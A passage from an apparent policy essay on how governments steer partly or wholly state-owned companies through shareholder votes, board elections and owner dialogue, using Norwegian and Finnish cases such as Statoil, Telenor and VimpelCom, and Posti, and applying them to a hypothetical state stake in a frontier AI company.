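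The Storting already gives the government a kind of standing authority when it approves sales. According to the Storting's *Innstilling frå næringskomiteen om statens eierandel i Telenor ASA*, a 2001 committee report on the state's stake in the telecoms company Telenor, the government had permission from June 2000 to sell down to 51 percent and had since asked to go towards 34 percent. For Statoil, the Storting set a floor of two thirds in 2001. These figures are all at or just above thresholds in company law, so parliament was deciding how much control to keep as well as how much to sell.

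The state's share fell below the floor, to 62.5 percent, when Statoil took over Norsk Hydro's oil and gas business in October 2007. The state then bought shares to return to 67 percent. It had lost little power in the meantime, because a 62.5 percent holder still casts at least two thirds of the votes whenever attendance is below about 94 percent.

A minister may agree to a share buy-back without asking parliament if a contract keeps the state's ownership percentage unchanged. Companies can usually buy and sell subsidiaries without parliamentary approval as a natural part of their business. In a wholly owned company, though, the government must go to parliament with any decision that would significantly alter the state's commitment or the nature of the company's activities.

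Because a parliamentary resolution reaches a company only through the general meeting, its effect depends on the size of the state's holding. In a wholly owned company the minister is the only voter, so the resolution passes as soon as the minister votes for it. With 34 percent, the minister can vote as parliament asked and still be outvoted. A parliament that approves a minority stake in an AI company may later pass resolutions that the company is free to ignore, unless parliament turns them into law.

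### Once others hold shares

Article 10 depended on the minister being the only member of the general meeting. If Statoil had private shareholders, submitting its plans to the meeting would have meant showing them to every investor, and through them to rival oil companies. Sending the plans only to the ministry would have given the state an advantage over the other shareholders. The state probably had to give up the article to sell the shares at a good price.

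Norwegian law protects the other shareholders mainly through two sections of the companies acts. Section 4-1 sets out the principle of equal treatment. Section 5-21 forbids the general meeting to adopt a resolution likely to give some shareholders, or others, an unreasonable advantage at the expense of other shareholders or the company. The Norwegian Government accepts that both sections apply to the state even when it has a majority, and that they matter most when the state wants to give a company tasks that are not in the company's interests.

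Suppose a government owns 60 percent of an AI company and uses its majority to pass a resolution giving every ministry free use of the company's models. The other shareholders would bear 40 percent of the cost and get none of the benefit, so they would have a strong case under section 5-21. They would not have this objection if the ministries paid what other large customers pay.

A resolution to hold back a profitable model because criminals might misuse it would be harder to judge. The state would gain no money from it, but section 5-21 also covers advantages to people who are not shareholders, and investors could argue that the resolution made the public safer at their expense. The state could reply that a disaster would ruin the company too, so caution served all its owners. A court might accept either argument, depending on how likely the misuse was and how much income the company gave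 up.

The state's position is better if the rule is in the articles before investors buy their shares. Anyone who buys shares in a company whose articles already allow a release to be delayed has had the chance to read them and to pay less. Norway did something similar with Statoil. On 25 May 2001, while the state still owned all the shares, a general meeting adopted an instruction under which the company sells the state's oil and gas along with its own. That obligation was already in place when investors bought shares at the listing three weeks later.

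European state aid rules restrict the price a government can pay. Article 61 of the agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, prohibits aid that public authorities grant to an undertaking (a body engaged in economic activity) if the aid gives an economic advantage, favours certain undertakings or products, distorts competition and could affect trade between EEA states. EU members face an equivalent prohibition under their own treaty.

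The European Commission and the courts decide whether a state investment gives a company an advantage by comparing the state with a private investor. If the state invests on terms that a comparable private investor would have refused, the difference may be state aid. The Norwegian Government acknowledges that this limits how far it can pursue non-commercial aims through companies in competitive markets. Private investors would probably pay less for shares in an AI company whose articles let a government delay its products. A government that demanded such an article and still paid the full price could have trouble showing that its terms were commercial.

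The state could reduce the risk of giving state aid by investing alongside private funds in the same round, at the same price and under the same articles. It could also buy existing shares from an earlier investor, which puts no new money into the company. If the price was too high, though, the seller might be receiving aid. In Norway, the EFTA Surveillance Authority supervises the state aid rules, and the courts can also examine whether a payment was aid.

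## Electing the board and replacing it

Once the state has agreed the articles and paid for its shares, it uses its vote most regularly to elect directors. A state that keeps its officials off the board has to influence the company through the directors it elects, so it needs a careful way of choosing them and a reasonably quick way of replacing them.

### The yearly assessment

Norwegian ministries assess every board and every director once a year, including directors with another year left in their terms. According to the Norwegian Government, the ministry considers what each director has contributed to the company's goals, and whether the board's size, skills, effort or working methods call for a change. Directors normally serve up to two years, but the state may replace them sooner.

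In a wholly owned company, ministry staff interview the general manager and all the state-elected directors. They also try to interview the employee-elected directors, and they talk to the chair about possible changes to the board. The general manager can be a useful source, having worked with the directors all year. But the board supervises the general manager, who may prefer directors who ask few questions.

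The ministry then looks for candidates. It gives the most weight to expertise, meaning management and board experience and a good record in the company's industry. The state also considers whether candidates have enough time for the job and whether they add to the variety of backgrounds on the board. Under gender balance rules, a public company that elects nine directors needs at least four women and four men. Norway is phasing in gender balance requirements for private companies until 30 June 2028. According to Revisorforeningen, the Norwegian auditors' institute, since 30 June 2026 the rules have covered every private company with more than 30 employees or more than NOK 100 million in income.

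The Norwegian criteria for board members would be hard to meet at a frontier AI company. Few people have a good record in the industry, and most of them work for the company or a rival, or own shares in one. A ministry could easily end up with experienced executives from other industries who cannot tell whether a safety test was any good. The criteria allow a ministry to count the ability to judge safety tests as expertise, but a government that wanted it on the board would have to start looking for candidates long before the vote.

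Public companies elect directors at the annual general meeting, which must take place within six months of the end of the financial year, according to *The general meeting in a public limited company*, a guide from the Brønnøysund Register Centre, Norway's official company register. In a wholly owned company the meeting can be very small. The minutes of Mantena (2020), a state-owned train maintenance company, record an extraordinary general meeting on 26 November 2020, held on Teams because of the pandemic. The chair opened it, and a head of department from the trade ministry represented the state. After an election, the ministry normally meets the new directors of a wholly owned company to explain why the state owns the company and what it wants from it.

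In a board election, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, unless the shareholders' meeting has decided beforehand to hold a second vote in that case. Section 5-17 of Euronext's *Norwegian Public Limited Liability Act*, an English translation of the public companies law as it stood in 2014, sets this rule. A state with 34 percent could therefore elect its candidate against two rivals who split the other votes evenly, but would lose to a single rival backed by everyone else.

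### Nomination committees

In several partly owned companies, a nomination committee proposes members for the board and for the committee itself, and recommends their pay. The shareholders elect the committee at the general meeting, and its members normally include a ministry employee. The committee also interviews the directors, which ministry staff do in wholly owned companies, but the state still makes its own assessment of the board.

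The ministry's employee has to balance two roles. Under the Norwegian Code of Practice for Corporate Governance, a voluntary code written by investors, companies and the stock exchange, committee members should look after the common interests of all shareholders, but the employee's ministry has its own opinion of the board. If the rest of the committee disagrees with the ministry, the state can still vote against the committee's candidates at the general meeting. That would openly split the state from the other owners, so the employee has a strong reason to reach agreement earlier.

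Norwegian law does not generally regulate nomination committees, but it requires one at any financial institution whose assets have exceeded NOK 20 billion for more than a year. At other companies, the articles of association and instructions approved by the general meeting normally set out the committee's tasks. A government buying a minority stake in an AI company could ask for the articles to give it a place on the committee. The founders would probably give up less this way than by granting a board seat, because the committee does not make business decisions or read the board's papers. In the United States, a listed company's nominating committee normally consists of sitting directors, so a government investing there would have to negotiate an unusual arrangement.

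A state with ten percent of the shares could also ask for the right to name one director by itself. Under section 6-3 of the public companies law, the articles may let someone other than the general meeting elect some directors, as long as the general meeting still elects more than half. The power to remove a director belongs to whoever elected that director, so the other shareholders could not vote out the state's choice without first changing the articles.

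### The corporate assembly

Some large Norwegian companies have a corporate assembly between the shareholders and the board. The law requires one in companies with more than 200 employees, but a company and its employees may agree to have more employee directors instead. Few companies in the state's portfolio still have an assembly, the most important being Equinor.

A corporate assembly has at least 12 members. The general meeting elects two thirds of them, and the employees elect the rest from among themselves. The assembly elects the board and its chair. In an assembly of 12, a majority shareholder can normally choose eight members, who can outvote the four employee representatives. But a third of the members can demand a proportional election, in which each group wins seats in line with its votes. The four employee representatives could therefore prevent the other eight from filling the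 whole board. They can also demand that employees hold up to a third of the board seats, and at least two.

The corporate assembly decides on investments that are large for the company and on reorganisations that greatly affect the workforce, but only when the board proposes them. It also supervises the board, and its members may ask for information about the company. If a frontier AI company had such a body, a plan to build a huge data centre would probably come before it. Norway normally keeps ministry officials off corporate assemblies as well as boards, so the state would again have to rely on people it had chosen.

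In a wholly state-owned limited company, the general meeting elects the shareholders' directors even if there is a corporate assembly, so the minister does not have to go through the assembly. In a partly owned company with an assembly, a state that wants a new board must persuade the assembly to hold an election. If the assembly refuses, the state has to replace the assembly members whom the shareholders elected before it can replace the directors.

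### Whose interests directors serve

Directors owe their duty to the company and all its shareholders, even when a minister's vote put them on the board. The Norwegian Government says the board's main obligation is to the company "as an independent legal entity". Section 6-28 of the public companies law puts directors under the same ban on unreasonable advantages that section 5-21 places on the general meeting. Under section 6-17, directors may not accept payment for their board work from anyone but the company, and any payment from others goes to the company. A government therefore could not add to a director's fee to keep that director loyal.

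The OECD's *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises*, a survey of more than 30 economies, describes the board as an intermediary between the state and the managers, with ultimate responsibility for the company's performance. In a minority of the countries, governments bypassed the board by appointing executives themselves or by sending instructions through informal channels. The OECD thought this could reduce the value that boards add. Directors have less reason to study the board papers if they expect the government to bypass them.

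Suppose a government uses its votes to put a safety engineer on the board of an AI company. The engineer may argue that the company should delay a model because an accident could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a ban. These reasons concern the company's own interests, so the other directors have to take them seriously. But if the engineer argues for a very costly delay only because the minister wants it, the other directors can reply that the board may not make that choice for one shareholder's sake. Because the government cannot give the director orders later, it gains most from electing someone whose judgement it trusts.

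### Instructing the board

The state can lawfully give orders by passing a resolution at the general meeting. The board must in principle carry it out unless the resolution breaks the law or the articles, or treats other shareholders unfairly. In a wholly state-owned company, a director or general manager who disagrees with the resolution must have the objection recorded in the minutes. In a public company, section 5-22 allows any shareholder, any director or the general manager to ask a court to cancel an unlawful resolution, normally within three months.

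The state seldom uses its power to instruct the board, partly because an instruction makes it unclear who is responsible for the decision. If the decision goes wrong, the directors can say they were following orders, and the minister can say the directors knew the business better.

Giving a company orders could cost the state more than the capital it invested. For most Norwegian companies the extra risk is probably modest, but the damage from a frontier AI model could far exceed the value of the company that made it. If the state had ordered the model's release, the victims would have good reason to sue the state, which can pay more than a bankrupt company. An order to hold the model back would carry a smaller risk, mainly from investors claiming lost profits.

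Directors may also resign over an instruction. If this happened at an AI company, the government might have to find a new board during a dispute about safety, from the small group of people who understand the technology. It should have candidates ready before it votes for an instruction.

Norway sometimes appears to use the power. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Innkalling til ekstraordinært foretaksmøte i Bane NOR SF* (2021) is the transport ministry's notice of an extraordinary meeting of the state's railway infrastructure company on 13 December 2021, two months after a new government took office. The agenda included items to stop putting operations and maintenance out to tender and to change the articles. In October 2022 the same government said in its white paper that it was cautious about instructing companies on individual matters.

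The two positions can be reconciled. The state owns all of Bane NOR, so there are no other shareholders to protect. The company mainly carries out public policy, and ministers would have to answer to parliament for railway maintenance whatever the board did. None of this would be true of a competitive AI company with private investors, where an instruction would have all the drawbacks that the white paper describes.

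### From complaint to new board

If a company performs badly over time, or departs significantly from what the state expects, the ministry first raises the problem in the owner dialogue. It asks for the reasons and the board's plan for improvement, and either side may commission an analysis. If this fails, the state can use its votes. It may attach an explanation to a vote, refuse the company new capital, or replace some or all of the directors. The white paper sets no deadline for the talks, so the ministry must judge when they have failed.

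The state can wait for the annual meeting to replace directors, even if none is due for re-election. Any shareholder in a public company may add an item to the agenda by writing to the board at least a week before the deadline for sending out the notice. A listed company must give 21 days' notice, so the state has to write at least 28 days before the meeting.

The state can also demand an extraordinary general meeting. In a public company, this takes five percent of the share capital, and the board must ensure that the meeting takes place within a month. In a private company, the threshold is ten percent, according to the Norwegian accounting journal Revisjon og Regnskap (2024). The notice period for a private company is one week, according to Revisorforeningen. For a public company, it is two weeks if unlisted and three if listed, according to Euronext's translation of the public companies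 law.

A state that is a private company's only shareholder can act faster than this, because an extraordinary meeting can go ahead without a board decision if every shareholder agrees. The table counts a month as 30 days.

| Day | Wholly owned private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry decides to act, and can in principle hold the meeting the same day | The state sends the board a written demand that names the matter |
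| 7 | Earliest meeting with the usual notice | The board can still wait two days before sending the notice |
| 9 | | Last day to send notice of a meeting on day 30 |
| 21 | | Earliest meeting, if the board sent the notice on day 0 |
| 30 | | Last day for the meeting |
| 31 | | If the board has not called a meeting, any shareholder can ask the district court to do so |
| 52 | | Earliest meeting if the court acts at once and gives the usual notice |

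Several details can change these dates. A listed company that allows electronic voting can cut its notice period to two weeks if two thirds of the votes and capital at a general meeting approve, and the approval lasts until the next annual meeting. If the board is hostile, the state might persuade a court to act before the month is over, once it is too late to send the notice on time. In wholly state-owned companies, special rules govern how meetings are called, and the Auditor General, who checks the state's finances for parliament, has a right to notice and may attend, so day 0 is the earliest legal date for a meeting but not a likely one. State enterprises such as Bane NOR have their own law. Parliament adopted a new version in its 2024–25 session, according to the text it published, so a ministry should check which version is in force before it relies on older deadlines.

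The demand should mention both removing the old directors and electing new ones, because the meeting normally cannot decide matters not on its agenda. Removing a director takes an ordinary majority of the votes cast, and the public companies law does not require the shareholders to give a reason. At least in private companies, the old directors cannot block the vote by keeping their allies away, because no minimum number of shareholders has to attend, according to Altinn, the government's website for businesses. New directors start on the day of their election unless the meeting decides otherwise.

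The general meeting cannot remove directors elected by employees. In a public company with more than 50 employees and no corporate assembly, these directors can make up a third of the board. If shareholders replace the other six directors on a board of nine, the new directors have a majority, and the three elected by employees still know what happened under the old board.

The board dismisses the chief executive, unless the articles give that power to the general meeting or the corporate assembly. A minister who wants a new chief executive therefore has to convince the board or elect a different board. A new board could meet on the day of its election, so in a listed company that cooperated fully, a new chief executive could be in place about three weeks after the state's demand.

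Most of the work comes before day 0. The ministry needs candidates who are willing to join a troubled company, and if the state owns only part of the company, the ministry also needs to know how the other shareholders will vote. A state with ten percent of an AI company can force a meeting but will lose the vote unless other shareholders join it. Demanding a meeting may still be worthwhile, since the board has to defend itself to all the owners at once. Directors often leave before a vote, as the chair of Telenor did in 2015 after the minister withdrew her confidence in him.

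### The Mongstad overrun

The best-known change of board at a Norwegian state company followed the expansion of Statoil's Mongstad refinery, north of Bergen. In 1987 it became clear that the work would cost much more than planned, and most accounts put the overrun at about NOK 6 billion. The board left, and so did Arve Johnsen, who had been chief executive since the company's first year. Harald Norvik replaced him in 1988.

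The state still owned every share, so the minister could have replaced the directors at a general meeting whenever he wished. The legal difference between resigning and being voted out is therefore fairly unimportant here, because directors who have lost a sole owner's confidence have little to gain by waiting for the vote. The oil and energy minister, Arne Øien, stayed in office until the government changed in 1989. By contrast, the government fell in 1963 after the Kings Bay mine explosion, which killed 21 people. Those deaths were much graver than a loss of money, so the comparison gives an AI minister little reason to expect that changing the board would be enough after a fatal accident.

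It is harder to say how much the state knew before the crisis. Article 10 required Statoil to submit any essential change to its plans and to report every six months, so the ministry had a right to learn about the rising costs during the work. Either the reports understated the problem, perhaps because Statoil's own managers had not grasped it, or the ministry received a warning and did too little about it. Better reporting would have helped in the first case. In the second, the state had the information and the votes but needed officials willing to use them.

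Replacing the board could not recover the money already spent at Mongstad, but it could affect how Statoil ran the rest of the project and later ones. The state would have less time to correct a frontier AI company this way. If the company were listed and released a dangerous model on the day the state demanded a meeting, the model would have been in use for at least three weeks before shareholders could vote. Replacing the board would be useful mainly when the state noticed a pattern of poor decisions before one of them did serious harm.

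## Finding out what the company is doing

A state can notice a pattern of poor decisions only if it hears about them. With no officials on the board, the state depends on what the company publishes, reports at the general meeting, and says in the owner dialogue.

### What the ministry and the company discuss

According to the Norwegian Government, the ministry and the company discuss the company's results and prospects, its work on the state's expectations, and any particular issues at the quarterly meetings. The ministry may ask why a company is entering a new country, whether it can manage the extra risk, or how it works out executive bonuses. The ministry also tells commercial companies what return it requires, usually for up to five years at a time.

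The board chooses who attends meetings with the ministry, but the ministry normally asks the chair of a wholly owned company to come regularly, and the chair of a partly owned one to come as often as possible. It also talks to the chair between meetings and, when it thinks this useful, meets the whole board once a year. If only managers attend, the state expects them to tell the board what was said. Otherwise the managers would control what the owner and the board learned about each other.

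The accounting firm Deloitte's *Review* (2016), ordered by the board of the telecoms company Telenor, describes one such dialogue. Telenor and the ministry began meeting quarterly in 2007, after a white paper had made the dialogue more formal. The meetings followed a fixed agenda that was mostly financial and drew on public information. The two also wrote and telephoned between meetings, and from 2012 they held a yearly meeting on corporate responsibility.

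Telenor also used the dialogue for its own purposes. Until 2010 much of it concerned Russia, where Telenor was fighting another large shareholder for control of the mobile operator VimpelCom. Telenor and the ministry discussed how the government could help through its contacts with the Russian authorities. An AI company with a state shareholder would probably seek similar help with export licences or electricity supply.

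### Why a comment is not an instruction

Whatever an official says in the owner dialogue is legally a comment from one shareholder, which the board may follow or ignore. Parliament's control committee asked about this in May 2016, when it wanted to know how Telenor followed "steering signals" from the ministry. Tore Bråthen, a law professor, replied that such signals have no legal effect, although directors may take into account what they think the owner wants, according to the hearing transcript, Stortinget's *Åpen høring i kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen* (2016).

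The state also has a legal reason to be careful with informal pressure. Since 2006, Norwegian company law has allowed claims for damages against anyone who contributes to harm that a director causes. An owner who pressures a director hard enough may therefore share liability for the director's mistake. Suppose an official calls the chair of an AI company to urge the release of a model before a trade summit, and the model then causes serious damage. The state might have to defend that call in court, even though it gave no order at a general meeting.

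A majority owner's comments carry particular weight because the chair knows that the ministry assesses every director once a year and has the votes to replace them. But under the legal rule, the board is still responsible for its decisions and cannot defend a bad one by saying that the ministry seemed to want it.

### What the owner may know

A wholly owned company may tell the state more than it tells the public, and the ministry normally discusses with the company what it should report and how often. State enterprises must also send in their board minutes. A partly owned company normally treats the state like any other shareholder, but its board can make exceptions, for example for deals that need a large owner's vote. The Norwegian Government also mentions matters likely to attract so much attention that the company has a special need to inform its large owners. A serious accident with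 an AI model would presumably be such a matter.

Gudmund Knudsen, a lawyer who has written on ministers' powers as owners, told the 2016 hearing that the ministry has no enforceable right to information from Telenor outside the general meeting. He said no general rule stops Telenor from volunteering it, because company law contains no general duty of confidentiality. The board decides what to share, and the ministry should in principle respect its judgement, because the board is responsible for protecting sensitive information. Knudsen said that in practice companies share a good deal of information informally with their large shareholders, private or public.

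Any shareholder can ask questions at the general meeting. Under Norwegian company law, the directors and the general manager must give the information they have on the accounts, the company's finances and the matters up for decision, unless an answer would do the company disproportionate harm. The other shareholders are entitled to the same answer, so the state can't insist on a private one and depends on the board's goodwill for anything said in private. This is a poor fit for a frontier AI company, because a government would most want to know the details of a dangerous test result, which the company should not share with all its investors.

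Shareholders can also ask for an investigation. Any shareholder may propose one at the general meeting. If holders of a tenth of the capital represented there support it, a shareholder can ask a court to order the investigation even if the majority voted against it. A state with ten percent of a company could therefore use this right without support from other shareholders. Bråthen pointed out that in the Telenor case, the state could have sought an investigation of Telenor but not of VimpelCom, in which it held no shares. A government buying into the parent company of an AI group should check whether the right would cover the subsidiary that trains the models.

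### Inside information

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Norway also applies, listed companies face stricter rules about unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price. They must publish it as soon as possible, unless they have a legitimate reason to wait and can keep it secret. Until then, they may tell only people who need it for their work or duties, and those people may not trade on it or pass it on.

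A company may share information with a large owner before the market gets it. The trade ministry must have known of the plan to split up Kongsberg before the market did, because it had already given its provisional support. In 2015 the Oslo stock exchange contacted Telenor about information that the ministry had just received on VimpelCom. Bjørndal's article *Børsen ser på saken* in the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* quoted the exchange's spokesman as saying that sharing inside information only with the largest shareholder would not necessarily be unlawful.

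A ministry that accepts inside information cannot trade the shares until the information is public or out of date, and the minister cannot freely repeat it in parliament. In 2016, the chair of the control committee told witnesses not to reveal confidential information in open session, but to say that they had some so that the committee could consider meeting in private. These restrictions give officials a reason to prefer not to receive inside information, especially when they are planning to sell shares. A government that bought AI shares partly to monitor the technology would need to be willing to receive it anyway.

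### The Auditor General

The Office of the Auditor General reports to parliament on how ministers manage the state's shares. In companies the state wholly owns, it can also make inquiries and attend general meetings, where parliament would otherwise have no representative.

In a partly owned company, the Auditor General has no comparable right to attend and mainly audits the ministry. It can examine whether officials asked sensible questions, but is poorly placed to find out whether the company answered truthfully. A government taking a minority stake in an AI company could negotiate wider access for its auditor, preferably before buying the shares.

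### Telenor and VimpelCom

The state owns 54 percent of Telenor, which held about a third of VimpelCom and could nominate three of its directors. VimpelCom had got mobile licences in Uzbekistan with the help of payments to Takilant, a company registered in Gibraltar and connected to the Uzbek president's daughter. In February 2016 VimpelCom agreed to pay $795 million to settle bribery cases with the American and Dutch authorities. Deloitte did not find that Telenor's employees had taken part in the corruption, but Telenor had failed to handle a warning properly.

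In August 2011 a Telenor employee on loan to VimpelCom became concerned about a proposed consulting agreement with Takilant connected with 4G licences. He challenged VimpelCom's managers and reported his concern to his superior at Telenor, but the warning took more than four years to reach the minister.

| When | Who learned of the 2011 warning |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | The employee's superior at Telenor, followed by other senior executives and some of the directors Telenor had nominated to VimpelCom's board |
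| March 2014 | Jon Fredrik Baksaas, Telenor's chief executive |
| 7 December 2014 | Telenor's board |
| September 2015 | Telenor's head of public affairs, whose department handled contact with the ministry |
| 23 October 2015 | Monica Mæland, the trade minister |
| 30 October 2015 | Parliament's control committee, by letter from the minister |

The ministry had been asking about Uzbekistan for much of that time. In her opening statement to the control committee, *Innledende innlegg næringsminister Monica Mæland*, Mæland (2015) said that Telenor first told the ministry about possible corruption in October 2012, when the case was already public. Swedish television had reported on similar payments by another telecoms company, TeliaSonera. In a letter that November, Telenor told the ministry that VimpelCom had given written assurances that its investments complied with American law. Trond Giske,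 the minister at the time, found the letter too general and asked for more.

He got it at a meeting on 18 December 2012. According to Telenor's summary, its representatives told him that VimpelCom had dealt with the same partner as TeliaSonera, but had checked the legal position first and paid more reasonable sums. Baksaas and the chair, Svein Aaser, both attended. Neither knew of the 2011 warning at the time, so they apparently passed on in good faith an account that some of their colleagues had reason to doubt.

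By November 2014 Baksaas did know about the warning. After critical reports in the newspaper *Klassekampen*, he and Aaser met Mæland, and Telenor followed up with a letter, *Orientering om VimpelCom Ltd* (2014). The letter said that the media reports worried the board and the management, and described what Telenor had done about the case since 2012, but it left out the warning. When the board heard of the warning in December, it understood from an outside lawyer that the employees had not broken Norwegian law by failing to pass it further up the company. Deloitte thought the board should have asked for a closer review.

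The ministry then emailed Telenor more precise questions on 22 December, including whether either company's board had considered the Takilant deals. Telenor replied on 7 January 2015 that it had known nothing of the deals until VimpelCom disclosed them in March 2013. This is hard to reconcile with what Telenor's representatives had told Giske in December 2012, and Deloitte concluded that Telenor had more detailed knowledge by then. An official with a full note of the 2012 meeting might have noticed the inconsistency.

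On the day of that letter, Aaser asked VimpelCom's chair in writing whether the chair still had confidence in his managers, and got a reply in general terms. Telenor had much the same trouble getting information from VimpelCom as the ministry had with Telenor. It held investor meetings with VimpelCom, inspired by its meetings with its own large shareholders, but VimpelCom would not discuss the investigation in any detail. Telenor's nominees on VimpelCom's board had not solved the problem either. When one of them asked in 2007 about compliance with American bribery law, managers misled them.

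The control committee held its first hearing on 14 January 2015. Mæland testified that corporate responsibility and VimpelCom's business in Uzbekistan had come up at eight meetings with Telenor since she took office. She said the information had stayed within the rules on equal treatment of shareholders, and that investigating crimes was a job for the police. From what Telenor had told her, she judged that its board took corruption seriously. By then, the board had known of the warning for 38 days. Baksaas said at the hearing that he was not bound by any confidentiality restrictions, but did not mention the warning.

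The ministry had another source but could do little with its information. The day before the hearing, an anonymous "VIP Whistleblower" emailed the ministry to allege further deals with companies linked to the president's daughter. The ministry asked Telenor for a statement, and Telenor replied in general terms and advised caution about anonymous allegations.

After becoming chief executive in August 2015, Sigve Brekke came across documents while working on the sale of the VimpelCom shares and informed the board, according to The Local's *Telenor CEO was behind chairman exit* (2015). He and Aaser told Mæland on 23 October. She asked for the information in writing and received a letter on 28 October. Aaser resigned two days later. Newsinenglish.no quoted Mæland as saying, "I no longer have confidence in Telenor's chairman." In a statement published by Telenor, Aaser said he and the ministry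 "had different views" on how to handle the case.

Deloitte accepted that confidentiality had made the case difficult. Telenor's nominees could not freely share what they learned at VimpelCom, and some of Telenor's lawyers were advising both the nominees and the company itself. But Deloitte mainly blamed fragmented handling, because senior managers never brought together the people who each knew part of the story. Guro Slettemark of Transparency International's Norwegian branch told the 2016 hearing that she had read Deloitte's report and had trouble seeing which confidentiality rules could have stopped the warning from going further. Deloitte found no sign that anyone had withheld information on purpose. Its mandate did not include interviewing anyone at the ministry, so its account of the dialogue between Telenor and the ministry comes mainly from Telenor's side.

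A government official on Telenor's board would have heard about the warning in December 2014, more than ten months before the minister did. The board knew nothing about it for the three years before that, so the official would not have known either. The state could have done more about those years by asking the board every year how a serious warning from an employee would reach it.

### Aker Solutions

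The state's position was weaker in a dispute at Aker Solutions, an engineering company, in 2009. In 2007 the state had bought 30 percent of Aker Holding, which owned about 40 percent of Aker Solutions, so the state's indirect share in Aker Solutions was about 12 percent. Most of the rest of Aker Holding belonged to Aker, the investment group controlled by the businessman Kjell Inge Røkke.

In the spring of 2009 Aker Solutions agreed to buy several businesses and shareholdings from Aker. Røkke's group was on both sides of the deal, and other shareholders feared that Aker Solutions was paying too much. Sylvia Brustad, then the trade minister, objected publicly. The ministry and Aker argued about whether the purchases needed the approval of a general meeting and whether Aker had given the state proper notice. Who in the ministry knew what, and when, is less clear than in the Telenor case.

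The state owned 30 percent of Aker Holding, which held shares in Aker Solutions. The state's stake was just short of a blocking minority, so it depended on whatever else it had agreed with Aker. A telephone call to the ministry is easy to misread in that position. The caller may think of it as consulting an important partner and take silence as consent, while the official may think of it as a courtesy to a shareholder who has no say.

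Such deals are common in AI, where large cloud computing companies have invested in AI companies that buy computing power from them. A state with a small holding in an AI company would want written notice of its contracts with the main shareholders, early enough to object, and a clear statement of whether the state was being consulted or only informed.

### Posti

In 2019 the Finnish state owned all of the postal company Posti, yet the government lost track of who had decided what. Posti planned to move about 700 parcel sorters to a different collective agreement, which the union said would cut their pay heavily. A postal strike began on 11 November and lasted more than two weeks. Other unions joined in sympathy, and the airline Finnair had to cancel hundreds of flights.

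Sirpa Paatero, the minister responsible for state ownership, said she had not approved the transfer. Posti's chair, Markku Pohjola, said the owner had known of the plan and had not forbidden it. Paatero resigned on 29 November. Prime Minister Antti Rinne, who had defended the government's account, resigned on 3 December after the Centre Party, a coalition partner, said it had lost confidence in him.

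The state held every share, so it could have called a general meeting as soon as it heard of the plan and voted to stop it. It could also have said publicly that pay was a matter for the board. It did neither clearly enough, and ministers had to answer for a decision they said the board had taken.

### When nobody writes it down

At Telenor the chair left and the minister, Mæland, stayed, while at Posti the minister, Paatero, left. The cases differ in many ways, and a strike that stops the post and grounds aircraft puts a government under more pressure than a bribery case abroad. But Mæland also had letters from Telenor showing what the company had and had not told her, whereas Paatero was in a dispute over what people had or had not said in conversation.

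Such an argument can start without anyone lying. Suppose the chair of a partly state-owned AI company mentions to ministry officials at a quarterly meeting that the company will release a new model in the spring despite some worrying test results. The officials say nothing, because a comment might sound like an instruction. The Norwegian habit of caution makes this silence more likely. The chair assumes that the owner has no objection, while the officials think that nobody asked them. If the model then does serious harm, the chair can truthfully say that the ministry knew, and the minister can truthfully say that the board decided.

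The simplest remedy is a short note after each meeting. The ministry would list what it had asked and what the company had told it, and state that it had not approved anything. The company would have to confirm or correct the note, and correct any earlier answers that turned out to be wrong. If the ministry wanted to decide the matter itself, it would have to call a general meeting.

Others may later read the notes of a meeting between the state and a company. According to a January 2026 letter from the trade ministry (Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet, 2026), parliament's control committee wanted to see the ministry's owner dialogue with Telenor about Myanmar. The committee asked about the risks Telenor had weighed when it entered the country, and about what happened between the military coup of February 2021 and Telenor's exit. A chair who expects parliament to read the notes may say less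 at the meeting. An AI company would also worry about rivals and foreign intelligence services reading them.

A written answer can also be incomplete. Telenor's letter of 7 January 2015 responded to specific questions from its majority owner a week before a parliamentary hearing, but left out the warning. The correspondence helped the minister hold the chair responsible in October, but it did not help her learn of the warning any sooner.

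## Voting on pay, dividends and capital

People can disagree about what the state wanted in the owner dialogue, but at the general meeting the state has to vote, and the company counts the result. Apart from electing directors, shareholders deal with much the same matters every year.

| Matter | How often | What the vote does |
|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts and report | Every year | Approves the figures behind the dividend |
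| Dividend | Every year | Sets the payment, normally up to the amount the board proposes |
| Auditor | Fee every year, election when the post is open | Decides who checks the accounts, and for how much |
| Executive pay guidelines | At least every four years, and after any major change | Binds the board when it sets pay |
| Executive pay report | Every year | Gives the shareholders' opinion of last year's pay, which does not bind the board |
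| Share buybacks | Every year in companies that have a programme | Lets the board buy shares, within limits on number, price and time |
| New shares | When the company needs capital | Raises money, and can shrink the existing owners' percentages |

The law requires the two pay votes in listed companies. The Norwegian state has written the same duties into the articles of most of its unlisted companies, so the minister votes on pay there too.

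### Dividends and buybacks

Shareholders can reduce or refuse the dividend that the board proposes. The general meeting can approve more than the board proposes or accepts only if the state owns the whole company. A minister who wanted more cash from Equinor would have to persuade its board, even with 67 percent of the votes. The minister could vote for a larger payment from the power company Statkraft, which the state owns outright.

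How much a company can pay in dividends also depends on how it classifies its capital. Swedish companies may pay dividends only from "unrestricted" capital. On 22 December 2022, a deputy director from Sweden's finance ministry voted to move restricted capital at Vattenfall, a state-owned power company, to unrestricted capital, to improve its ability to pay a dividend in 2023 (Vattenfall, 2022).

A buyback is another way to return money to shareholders. The company buys its own shares in the market and later cancels them, which makes each remaining share a larger part of the company. If the state sold nothing, its percentage would rise. To prevent this, the company redeems some of the state's shares for cash at the same time. At the annual meeting on 12 May 2026, according to Equinor's minutes (2026), the shareholders cancelled 54.8 million repurchased shares and redeemed 111.3 million of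 the state's for about NOK 28 billion. The state's shares made up 67 percent of all the shares cancelled and redeemed, the same as its holding in the company. The shareholders also authorised the board to buy up to 78 million more shares within about a year, at between NOK 50 and NOK 1,000 each.

Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet reported that for 2025 the state received NOK 75.6 billion in dividends from all its companies and another NOK 44.5 billion from buybacks. Shareholder votes on dividends and buybacks are rarely contested. At Equinor in 2026, shareholders approved the accounts and dividend with 99.36 percent of the votes, and the new buyback authority with 99.73 percent.

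### Explaining and publishing a vote

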